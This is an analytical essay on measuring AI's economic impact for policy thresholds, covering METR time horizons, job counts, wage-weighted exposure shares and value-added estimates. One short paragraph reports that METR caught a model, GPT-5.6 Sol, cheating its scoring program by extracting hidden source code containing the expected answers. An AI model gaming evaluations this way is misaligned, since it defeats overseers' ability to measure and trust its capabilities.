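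Anthropic's more recent policy, the July 2026 version, uses a different measure for AI research. Its threshold depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

OpenAI still describes one of its goals partly by task length. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were found to complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. Both can be true, because the definition of an intern allows human direction and requires only that the system can do some tasks that would take a researcher a few days.

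### Raising the horizon without improving the AI

The choice of tasks can have a large effect on a model's estimated horizon because few tasks are near that horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours. A developer who trained a model on a few similar problems could have raised its horizon considerably. METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, which slightly changed the growth trend.

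Slow human workers also raise the horizon. If everyone METR timed had taken twice as long, every task would count as twice as long and every model's horizon would double, with no change in what the AI did. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could lower the measured horizon by timing its best engineers on code they already knew.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, tests how much such errors matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. Slow workers inflate horizons, but METR's use of successful attempts alone lowers them, and accounting for failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

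Forecasters can therefore trust the trend more than the level. At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date when AI reaches a given horizon by a little over four months. An error of that size may be acceptable in a forecast, but it is a serious problem for a fixed limit, such as the proposed halt at a two-month horizon.

Tasks that a program can score also favor AI. Companies train models through reinforcement learning, which works best when software can check the answer, so a suite of checkable tasks resembles what the models were trained on. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in METR's original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks.

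A model can also cheat the scoring program. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how many cheating attempts METR caught and how it scored them.

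## Counting jobs and workers

The number of jobs AI could affect is easier to picture than a task length, but "jobs" can mean at least four things. Each meaning gives a different number in the 100-worker economy.

| What the count includes | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Workers with at least one task AI can do | 100 |
| Workers with at least half of their tasks covered | 50 |
| Jobs AI could do entirely | 30 |
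| Full-time equivalents of the hours AI covers | 47 |

Eloundou and colleagues reported that 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. This count is only slightly stricter than the one in the top row.

The number of full-time equivalents AI saves is the hours it saves in a year divided by the hours in one working year. This number can be large even if no job disappears. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* assumes, from studies of people using AI at work, that current tools save about 25% of labor costs on the tasks where firms adopt them. If a firm with 1,000 employees saved 25% of the time on half of everyone's work, it would save 12.5% of its hours, or 125 full-time equivalents. But AI couldn't do any of the 1,000 jobs, so the firm could dismiss 125 people only if it passed their remaining work to the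 other 875 and wanted no more output than before. By the same arithmetic, the 2.2% of US work hours that AI saves is about 3.5 million full-time equivalents in a workforce of 160 million.

Converting hours into jobs also requires choosing the length of a working year. A million saved hours are 500 full-time equivalents if a year has 2,000 working hours, but 625 if it has 1,600.

### How 47% became 9%

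The best-known count of jobs comes from *The Future of Employment* by Frey and Osborne (2013), the working paper behind the 2017 study described earlier. They estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. An occupation was "high risk" if their model gave it a probability of automation above 70%. Each occupation gets a single score, so the count includes either all of its workers or none.

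Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept the 70% cutoff but scored individual workers. They used an international survey in which people reported their tasks at work to estimate how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with those tasks and with other characteristics of the worker and the firm, then predicted a new score for each person. Only 9% of American workers reached 70%. Frey and Osborne had scored bookkeeping clerks at 98%, but only 24% of these clerks do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 92%, the figure is 4%.

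I think the cutoff explains a good part of the difference between the two studies, which is often attributed to treating jobs as bundles of tasks. Most of Frey and Osborne's scores are very high or very low, while the scores in the later study are closer to the middle. A worker whose score drops from 92% to 65% leaves the count, although the job still looks fairly automatable. According to Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, a still later OECD study put 14% of jobs above 70% and another 32% between 50% and 70%, so lowering the cutoff to 50% would have raised its count from 14% to 46% of jobs.

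Osborne and Frey also object that Arntz and colleagues used sex, education and income to predict automation, so a taxi driver with a PhD looks safer from self-driving cars than one without. This criticism seems fair, but their own method also has a weakness, since it depends entirely on experts' labels for 70 occupations. *Behind the headline number*, a later critique, calls those subjective labels a major problem. Osborne and Frey stress that the 47% was never a forecast of how many jobs would disappear.

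### A threshold at 90% or at 100%

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, sorted US employment in 2024 by how much of the work generative AI could do. The right-hand column gives a running total of the bands, starting from the bottom.

| Share of the work AI could do | Share of employment | Employment in this band or higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4% | 100% |
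| Less than 50% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| 50% to 90% | 15.4% | 42.0% |
| 90% to 99% | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Suppose a policy takes effect once AI can do a quarter of all jobs. AI has already crossed that threshold if "can do" means at least 90% of the work in a job, but it is far below the threshold if "can do" means 100%. With the same AI capabilities, the count is 24 times higher under the 90% cutoff than under the 100% cutoff.

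The researchers describe these figures as shares of jobs, but in their appendix they define the bands as labels for single tasks. The 25.5% may therefore be a share of tasks weighted by employment, in which case those tasks could be spread across far more than a quarter of workers. The labels come from Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 study, so the 1.1% is probably too low for current AI. The choice of cutoff is no less important because of these problems.

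If the figures describe jobs, and AI could do 95% of each job in the 90% to 99% band, the work left over from 25 of them would fill 1.25 jobs. A 100% cutoff counts none of the 25, even though AI could do nearly all of the work, while a 90% cutoff counts them all, even if employers still need everyone who does them.

### Why the last tasks matter

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, discusses when this would be true. A lawyer freed from reviewing documents might spend the time on strategy and attract more clients, or there might be less legal work to do and fewer lawyers doing it.

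The hopeful case relies on the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

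aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the algebra. A worker with *h* hours and productivity *a* divides the time equally among *n* tasks, so each has quality *ah* ÷ *n*. If AI does *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, then:

output = *θ*ᵏ × (*ah* ÷ (*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In a simple example, a worker has ten tasks, a ten-hour day and a productivity of 1, meaning each hour spent on a task adds 1 to its quality. Output is the ten task qualities multiplied together. Without AI, the worker spends one hour on each task, so every task has quality 1 and output is 1. If AI does nine tasks at quality 1, the worker spends all ten hours on the last one and output rises to 10. If AI does the nine tasks at quality 0.8, output still rises, to 1.34, but at quality 0.7 it falls to 0.40.

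The gain is tenfold only if a lawyer who spends ten times as long on strategy gives advice ten times as good, which is hard to believe. It is smaller if each extra hour helps less than the one before. Even with the full gain, a firm would keep all of its workers only if customers bought ten times as much. Otherwise it would employ fewer workers, though they could be more productive and better paid.

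Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way. But a firm also has the most reason to automate the last remaining task. aleximas gives the example of a $10 million investment that automates one task. The firm saves the worker's whole salary if that was the only task left, but keeps paying the worker if 19 other tasks still need a person. One reader of the essay pointed out that workers might therefore become more and more valuable until firms suddenly don't need them. If so, a count of jobs that AI can do entirely could stay near zero for years and then jump, which would make it a poor early warning.

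Some researchers build the bottleneck into the score. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) gives the example of a task with five parts, of which AI can do only four. The average score is 0.8, but the paper uses the lowest score, which is 0. That is reasonable if the same person has to do all five parts, but too strict if the firm can give the fifth part to someone else.

### What the remaining work requires

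The difficulty of the remaining tasks can also determine whether a job gains or loses workers. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared the tasks of 303 US occupations in 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as requiring more expertise when the words in its description were rarer and more specialized.

When automation removed the easier tasks, the remaining work required more expertise. Fewer people could do it, so wages rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. When automation removed the harder tasks, more people qualified, so employment rose and wages fell. Computers took over many routine tasks in both of the occupations below, but the results were opposite.

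| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025) reports that employment of taxi drivers rose 249% between 2000 and 2020 while their inflation-adjusted wages stagnated, because drivers no longer had to know the best routes.

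So automation can change an occupation deeply while the number of people in it nearly triples. These historical averages, which run up to 2018, show that a high exposure score isn't enough to predict even whether employment will rise or fall, but they can't show which tasks AI will remove.

### Firms can redesign the job

Arguments about the last task usually assume that the job stays the same, which Osborne and Frey doubt. Farm laborers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but in rich countries nearly all of them ended up using tractors. Companies may likewise simplify their work to suit the machine.

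Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that firms may give AI even steps that people do better. Checking AI's work takes time, and a person who does a middle step has to check AI's work before and after it. If AI does the whole sequence, someone checks only the final result.

Suppose a job has three steps, and each check of AI's work takes a person eight minutes. AI succeeds 90% of the time on the first and last steps but only 60% on the middle one, which a person can do in ten minutes. If AI tries again after each failure, the middle step needs 8 ÷ 0.6 = 13.3 minutes of checking on average, so the person can do it faster. The other two steps need 8.9 minutes of checking each, and the job takes 27.8 minutes of human time. If AI instead does all three steps in a row and a person checks only the final result, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 48.6% of the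 time, and the job takes 8 ÷ 0.486 = 16.5 minutes of human time on average.

Demirer and colleagues found patterns in records of Claude use that fit this theory. AI does neighboring steps together more often than expected by chance, and it does fewer steps where the exposed ones are scattered. Part of the evidence is indirect because O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, and the researchers had a language model supply it. They also checked the results against processes that practitioners had documented.

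Freelance work may already be changing in this way. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-related job posts on the platform Upwork combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI. These posts also have fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than those of other posts in the same category and month. But freelance projects are much easier to rearrange than permanent jobs.

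Redesigning jobs doesn't necessarily move people to work that AI can't do. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) used a model to redesign 10,000 public-sector roles, and average exposure to AI fell only from 0.456 to 0.447. Two-thirds of the replacement tasks explicitly involved checking AI's output. This may reflect the model's tendencies more than what managers would do.

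Redesign can also eliminate other jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that protecting a senior job's tasks can preserve that job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. I find the case for redesign convincing over a decade or so, and the O-ring argument more convincing over a year or two, since firms need time to reorganize. A threshold based on "entire jobs" should therefore specify whether it covers jobs as they are now or as firms could redesign them around AI.

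### Employment as a threshold

A policy could avoid all these estimates by waiting for employment to fall. Employment is easy to understand and governments already measure it, but it reacts late. Agriculture employed over 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now, a change that took most of a century. AI may spread much faster, but firms still have to buy it, reorganize and decide what to do with their staff. Tangermann (2026) reports in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* that more than 90% of surveyed executives said AI had had no impact on employment. A safety policy that waited for job losses could respond to a dangerous capability years late.

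Employment also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. In the Penn Wharton data, employment fell 0.7% between 2021 and 2024 in the fully exposed category and grew 9.9% in the category with no exposure. The gap had already opened by 2022, when employment had grown 1.9% in the fully exposed category and 5.5% in the unexposed one, though ChatGPT was not released until November of that year.

Company announcements are more timely but very erratic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives 75,321 for November, up 71% from October. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of these cuts, more than 16 times the October figure, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news site 中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI-related cuts would therefore have fallen far short of a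 threshold of 10,000 a month in October and well exceeded it in November, though AI can't have improved that much in between.

The yearly totals are also hard to interpret. From January to November, job cuts blamed on AI rose 160% from the year before, to 142,393, while all announced cuts fell 41%. More than half of that fall came from government employers, who had announced unusually large cuts in 2025. The cuts blamed on AI were equal to less than 0.1% of American workers. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) gives an unemployment rate of 4.1% for October.

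Announced job cuts are plans, and some are scheduled years ahead. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030.

### Changing the count without changing the work

Companies decide what to call a layoff. Duneja (2026) reports in *The AI layoff question* that the airline Qantas presented 850 job cuts as part of an AI-driven overhaul while also moving some of the work overseas. The union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Blaming AI can make ordinary cost-cutting sound modern. If a count of AI layoffs triggered new regulation, companies would instead have a reason to call the same cuts a restructuring.

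Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice to employers that a layoff plan should name the work AI changes. A threshold based on AI layoffs should at least require employers to identify that work, so that an auditor can check whether AI does it.

A company can also shrink without laying anyone off. If a firm with 1,000 employees loses 10% of its staff each year and fills none of the posts, it has 729 employees after three years. Layoff counts don't include these losses, and decisions to leave posts unfilled may partly explain the drop, mentioned earlier, in young people starting exposed jobs.

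Contractors can distort the count in either direction. A firm that replaces 100 employees with 100 contractors reduces its payroll by 100 without automating anything. If AI then takes over the contractors' work, the payroll doesn't change. An AI company that had to report how many of its research staff AI had replaced could distort its count in the same way. Counting the hours that employees and contractors work per unit of output would make this harder, but a regulator would also need the contractors' records.

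## Weighting by wages

An hour of a surgeon's work and an hour of a cashier's have the same weight in a count of hours. Weighting by wages gives the surgeon's hour more weight because employers pay more for it. The calculation multiplies three numbers for each task that AI can do and adds up the results:

wages for exposed tasks = sum of (number of workers × pay per worker × task's time share)

Suppose a country has 100,000 paralegals who earn $60,000 a year and spend 20% of their time summarizing documents. If AI can do that task, the wages that count as automatable rise by 100,000 × $60,000 × 20% = $1.2 billion. Dividing the sum for all such tasks by the total pay of all workers gives the automatable share of the wage bill. Governments publish the number of workers and their pay for most occupations, so the time shares are the least reliable of the three inputs.

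### From task frequencies to time shares

Bouquet and Sheffi derive their time shares from O*NET's frequency ratings. They convert each worker's answer into a yearly count, such as 260 for "daily", 780 for several times a day and 2,080 for hourly or more. For each task, they average these counts across workers, counting those who never do the task as zero, and divide by the total for all tasks in the occupation. Farm labor contractors, for example, supervise workers about 471 times a year and recruit and hire about 246 times. Their seven tasks add up to about 1,960 times a year, so supervision makes up 24% of the job and hiring 13%.

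This method assumes that every instance of every task in an occupation takes equally long. Suppose someone writes one four-hour report a day and answers three ten-minute calls. The report is one of four instances, so the method gives it 25% of the work, although it takes 89% of the time. (The duration estimates by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are meant to fix this.)

Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by supposing that non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones. The original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones, but only 56% when non-routine tasks were assumed to take five times as long. They think task durations within a job are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one. That seems optimistic for office work, where a long report can easily take more than ten times as long as a phone call.

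### Why 42% of the work earns 51% of the pay

The table combines these time shares with GPT-4's exposure labels from 2023. The last column, calculated from the study's totals, gives average annual pay per full-time equivalent in 1999 dollars.

| What could halve the time the task takes | Share of labor | Share of wage bill | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither of the below | 42.9% | 33.6% | $29,400 |
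| A chatbot alone | 15.0% | 15.1% | $37,700 |
| AI built into other software | 42.0% | 51.2% | $45,700 |

In their abstract, Bouquet and Sheffi put the last group at "about 52%" of the wage bill and 42% of employment. Their detailed results give 51.2%, so the 52% is probably a rounding error. They count employment in full-time equivalents, not people.

The gap between 42% and 51% arises because work in the software group pays more than average. About 70% of the group's labor is non-routine mental work, such as legal writing, strategic planning and managing teams, and it pays $50,700 on average. The rest, mostly routine office work, pays about $33,900, below the sample average of $37,500. Nearly two-thirds of the labor in the unexposed group is manual. But the calculation assigns the same pay to all of a manager's hours, so an hour of data entry counts for more when a manager does it than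 when a clerk does.

The 51.2% is a share of employees' pay in the occupations with usable data, not of all US wages. Those occupations account for only 60.8% of employees' pay, and the sample leaves out the self-employed. The software group therefore earns at least 31% of all employees' pay, and could earn as much as 70% if all the occupations without usable data belonged in it.

### The Iceberg Index

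Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) give a much lower estimate in *The Iceberg Index*, that AI can perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. They listed the skills that 923 occupations require and cataloged more than 13,000 AI tools. A language model then inferred which skills each tool could perform, and people reviewed its answers. The index weights each skill by its importance to the job and by the occupation's wages and employment.

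A skill "overlaps" when a job requires it and AI has demonstrated it in at least one setting. If a tool can process documents for programmers, Chopra and colleagues assume that it could also do so for financial analysts. They acknowledge that this makes the figure an upper bound in one respect, but they consider it conservative in another because they counted only tools already in production, not everything the best models could do.

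This study and Bouquet and Sheffi's both weight by wages, so the choice of unit can't explain why the first arrives at 11.7% and the second at 51.2% for the software group alone. The criteria differ greatly, because Chopra and colleagues require an existing tool, while the 2023 labels also include tasks that would need software nobody has built.

Chopra and colleagues say repeatedly that the index does not forecast job losses. They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where the risk is but not when an earthquake will happen. A score of 12% means 12% of an occupation's wage value, not 12% of its jobs, according to Project Iceberg's FAQ, *The Iceberg Index*.

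Fortune's *MIT report* (2025) nevertheless said in its headline that AI can already replace nearly 12% of the US workforce, although the article explained that the index doesn't forecast layoffs. Even if AI eliminated jobs that made up 11.7% of wages, the number of jobs lost would depend on which ones they were. In the 100-worker economy, 11.7% of wages is about $380 an hour, the combined wages of five engineers or 19 care workers.

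### How a cost test changes the share

An employer has little reason to automate a task if the AI costs more than the workers. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts a task as worth automating only if an AI system as accurate as the workers would cost less over five years than their time. It applies this test to 414 tasks that computer vision could do, such as checking products for defects.

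Members of the team illustrate the test with a small bakery in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. Its five bakers cost $48,000 a year each and spend about 6% of their time checking the quality of ingredients, so automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. Svanberg and colleagues assume a vision system costs $1,765,000 to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain. At those prices, a bakery would need about 220 bakers to recover the engineering costs alone.

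Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, and vision tasks worth automating accounted for 0.4%. Calculated before rounding, the second figure is 23% of the first. At least one vision task was part of 36% of jobs, and at least one worth automating was part of 8%. A writer could accurately cite the same study for 36% of jobs or 0.4% of pay, though only the second figure is limited to tasks worth automating.

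The 23% applies if each firm builds its own system. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, it would rise to only 49%. If one system could do each task for the entire US economy, automation would be worthwhile for 88% of the pay. Sharing has an even larger effect in the newer model by Li and colleagues, where the share rises from about 11% to 96.7% if each industry group shares a system and to 99.6% if the whole economy does.

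Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sharing would spread quickly, because vendors must persuade many separate firms and some firms won't give up their data. They also expected language models to adapt to different settings more easily than vision models. The 23% is therefore a poor guide to what general-purpose models can do profitably now, but the method still applies.

The 100-worker economy shows how much a cost test can change a technical share. AI can do work that pays the care workers a total of $100 an hour, the clerks $750 and the engineers $900, which together make up 54% of all wages. In the table, each occupation is assumed to need its own system.

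| Cost of each system per hour | Work worth automating | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| $800 | Engineers' | 28% |
| $500 | Engineers' and clerks' | 51% |
| $80 | All three occupations' | 54% |

The AI's abilities are the same in every row. The care workers' record keeping passes the test last because it takes little time and pays badly, not because it is harder for AI.

### What wages measure well, and what they miss

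The best argument for weighting by wages is that wages approximate what the work is worth to employers. A firm that pays an engineer $75 an hour presumably expects at least that much in return, and Svanberg and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they test how valuable an AI system would have to be. Like a share of hours, a share of wages is hard to inflate by splitting tasks.

Weighting by wages also shows how much of the tax base is at risk, which matters to governments that rely on income and payroll taxes. If AI can do work that earns half of all wages, at most half of taxable pay is directly at risk. Where tax rates rise with income, the share of tax revenue at risk is higher if that work pays well. The actual loss would depend on how many workers lose pay and on how heavily the government taxes the profits of firms that replace them.

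Weighting by wages gives unpaid work no weight. If unpaid relatives did the work of the 50 care workers, total wages would fall from $3,250 to $2,250 an hour and AI's share would rise from 54% to 73%, although the same people would still need the same care. AI could therefore pass a wage-based threshold for doing nearly all work while families still do most of the caring.

Pay also depends on things other than the value of the work. Bouquet and Sheffi note that wages reflect institutions and "rents", meaning pay above what a worker would need to take the job. If a union raised the care workers' pay from $20 to $30 an hour, AI's share of wages would fall from 54% to 48%. Location also matters, because a clerk in an expensive city counts for more than one doing the same work in a small town. Some benchmarks partly avoid the problem by using the prices clients paid for particular projects.

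Chopra and colleagues add that wages leave out stability, autonomy and the chance of promotion. Wages also don't measure danger. A small team that designs safeguards for an AI model may earn a tiny fraction of a company's payroll, but whether AI can do the team's work should matter a great deal in a safety policy.

### When AI lowers the pay for what it can do

A more serious problem is that AI can change the wages used as weights. Suppose AI improves until it can do 70% of the engineers' work instead of 60%, while competition from AI lowers the clerks' pay from $25 to $15 an hour and the engineers' from $75 to $50.

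| | Before | After, at current pay | After, at original pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours AI can do | 47 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Pay for those hours | $1,750 | $1,250 | $1,900 |
| Total pay | $3,250 | $2,450 | $3,250 |
| Share of wages | 54% | 51% | 58% |

AI can do more work than before, but its share of current wages has fallen. If a policy set its threshold at 55% of wages, the improved AI would exceed it only at the original pay. Pay changes can also bias the share upward. If pay fell only for the care workers, from $20 to $15, perhaps because people who had lost other jobs were competing for care work, the original 54% would rise to 57.5% with no improvement in the AI.

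Some evidence suggests that AI has started to affect pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, identifying the most exposed ones from records of Claude use. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in those occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. A loss that large suggests that pay is about 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, rather than that its growth rate fell by 6.7%, for example from 3% to 2.8%.

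This is weak evidence that AI is the cause. The estimated decline was 24.3% for service workers and undetectable for top earners, and low-paid workers' wage growth may have slowed for other reasons after the labor shortages of 2021 and 2022. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that effects on the labor market so far look small and somewhat mixed.

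Automation does not always lower pay, either. In Autor and Thompson's data, employment of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell by nearly a third between 1980 and 2018, but hourly pay rose enough that their wage bill fell only about 5%, assuming hours per worker stayed the same. A government that tracked only the wage bill would have missed most of the decline in jobs.

### Choosing the country, the benefits and the year

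Calculating a wage share requires choosing whose pay to use. If the firm in the example moved its 30 clerks' jobs to a country where clerks earn $5 an hour, AI's share of its wages would fall from 54% to 43%. An AI company could move jobs in this way to stay below a threshold measured on its own payroll. A policy could prevent this by valuing each kind of work at a standard rate of pay.

A worldwide threshold also depends on the exchange rate used to compare wages. Suppose AI can do all the work of ten people who earn $40 an hour in a rich country and none of the work of 100 people who earn $2 an hour in a poor one. AI can then do work that earns 67% of wages at market exchange rates. If $2 buys as much in the poor country as $6 does in the rich one, adjusting for prices lowers the share to 40%. Measured by hours, the share is 9%.

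Benefits such as health insurance and pensions raise the cost of employing people. Svanberg and colleagues allow for them by dividing wages by 0.69, which adds about 45%. Adding the same percentage to everyone's pay doesn't change a wage share, because the top and bottom of the fraction rise by the same proportion. But it would raise the Iceberg Index's $1.2 trillion to about $1.7 trillion. It can also change the result of a cost test. An AI system that costs $1.2 million is more expensive than $1 million in wages but less expensive than $1.45 million in wages and benefits.

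An occupation's weight also depends on whether a study uses median or mean wages. Chopra and colleagues use the median, while Svanberg and colleagues use the mean. If four people in an occupation earn $50,000 and a fifth earns $300,000, the median is $50,000 and the mean is $100,000, so using the median halves the occupation's weight.

The base year is probably the easiest of these choices to abuse. Svanberg and colleagues used wages from 2022, before competition from chatbots could have had much effect. A company that wanted a low figure could update the wages after pay for exposed work had fallen, and one that wanted to advertise its AI could keep the old ones. In the example above, the figure is 51% with the updated wages and 58% with the old ones. Adjusting for inflation doesn't help, because it changes everyone's pay by the same percentage. Whoever sets the threshold has to name the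 year and the wage data in advance.

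## Weighting by value added

Weighting by value added counts the income that a share of wages leaves out. Because value added sums to GDP, economists can use the weights to predict how much richer AI will make a country. This prediction works well when AI makes a few tasks somewhat cheaper, but it fails when AI makes half of all work nearly free. In that case, AI's share of value added can fall even as AI does more of the work.

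### Hulten's theorem

The prediction relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes:

productivity gain ≈ sum over tasks of (task's share of GDP × fraction by which its cost falls)

In symbols, Δln(TFP) ≈ Σ *sᵢ* × *cᵢ*, where *sᵢ* is task *i*'s share of GDP and *cᵢ* is the cost saving. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all inputs combined.

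Suppose a country spends $10 of every $100 on a task and AI cuts the task's cost by a fifth. The same work now takes $8 worth of labor and machines. The other $2 worth can make something else, so total output rises by about 2%. In the 100-worker economy, the tasks AI can do account for 32% of value added, so making them 25% cheaper would raise output by about 8%.

This works only if wages and prices roughly match the value of what people and machines could produce elsewhere, and if the people and machines that AI frees are then used elsewhere. The change must also be small enough that each task's share of GDP stays about the same.

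### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate how much AI would add to US productivity over ten years. Tasks exposed to AI made up about 20% of the economy. Acemoglu counted only 23% of that, the proportion that Svanberg and colleagues had found worth automating in the case of computer vision, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. Early experiments with chatbots suggested that AI saves about 27% of a task's labor cost. Labor is slightly more than half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Then:

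4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He lowered the estimate to under 0.53% to allow for harder tasks.

The weakest input is probably the 23% figure, which applies to vision systems that each firm builds for itself. Without it, the calculation gives 20% × 14.4% = 2.9%.

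Critics also object to what the estimate leaves out. Acemoglu distinguishes several channels through which AI could raise productivity, and *Contra Acemoglu on AI* goes through each. The 0.66% covers the automation of tasks and AI's help with tasks that people keep, but not improvements in work that machines already do or new tasks that AI makes possible.

According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Aghion and Bunel questioned Acemoglu's inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. Over a decade that is about 7%, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. With a saving of 14.4%, the affected tasks would have to make up almost half of GDP to produce a gain that large. If they made up only 4.6% of GDP, the same formula would give a gain of 4.6% even if AI did them for free. So the disagreement must be mostly about how much of the economy AI affects, and less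 about how much AI saves on each task.

The surveys of time savings provide a rough check. If AI already saves 2.2% of US work hours, and labor earns about 60% of GDP, the theorem implies a productivity gain of about 1.3%, twice what Acemoglu expected over the entire decade. But this estimate rests on two uncertain assumptions: that people report their savings accurately, and that they put the saved time to equally valuable use. Syverson (2026) points out that economy-wide data can't yet show whether AI is affecting productivity, because the technology is new and productivity is hard to measure.

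Some later estimates are far higher. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, modeled three scenarios. AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth by 2030 in the modest scenario, while growth reaches 15% a year in the extreme one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists' median forecast is 3.5% annual growth if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 2.5% when they allow for all possibilities. The extra percentage point would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050.

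### When half of the work becomes free

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, which is well beyond the small changes that Hulten's theorem describes. The result then depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. At σ = 0, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. As σ rises, tasks can replace one another more easily, but while σ is below 1, the scarce tasks still limit output.

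For small changes σ hardly matters. With Acemoglu's inputs, output rises by 0.67% at σ = 0 and by 0.69% at σ = 0.5. To see what happens with large ones, suppose the tasks that AI takes over start with a share *s* of all costs, and their price falls to a fraction *p* of its old level. If σ is the same for all tasks, the cost of producing one unit of output falls from 1 to:

unit cost = [*s* × *p*^(1−σ) + (1 − *s*)]^(1/(1−σ))

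If the tasks become free, *p* is 0 and the first term disappears. Suppose also that everyone who used to do them moves to the remaining tasks. The economy then has as much labor as before, and output rises in inverse proportion to unit cost:

output after ÷ output before = (1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ))

When half of the work becomes free, output doubles at σ = 0 because the remaining tasks get twice as many workers. It quadruples at σ = 0.5. The second doubling comes from using much more of the free work, which partly makes up for the scarcity of the rest. If no workers moved to other tasks, only this second effect would remain, and the exponent would be −σ/(1−σ).

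The table gives the factor by which output grows.

| Starting cost share of the tasks that become free | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.5, but nobody changes tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 464 | 10,000 | 100 |

Unlimited legal research doesn't produce unlimited legal services if a person still has to appear in court. Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links, and they limit an economy much as the last tasks left to automate limit a job. Most of the gain from automation therefore comes late. At σ = 0.5, making the first half of the work free multiplies output by 4, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by 100.

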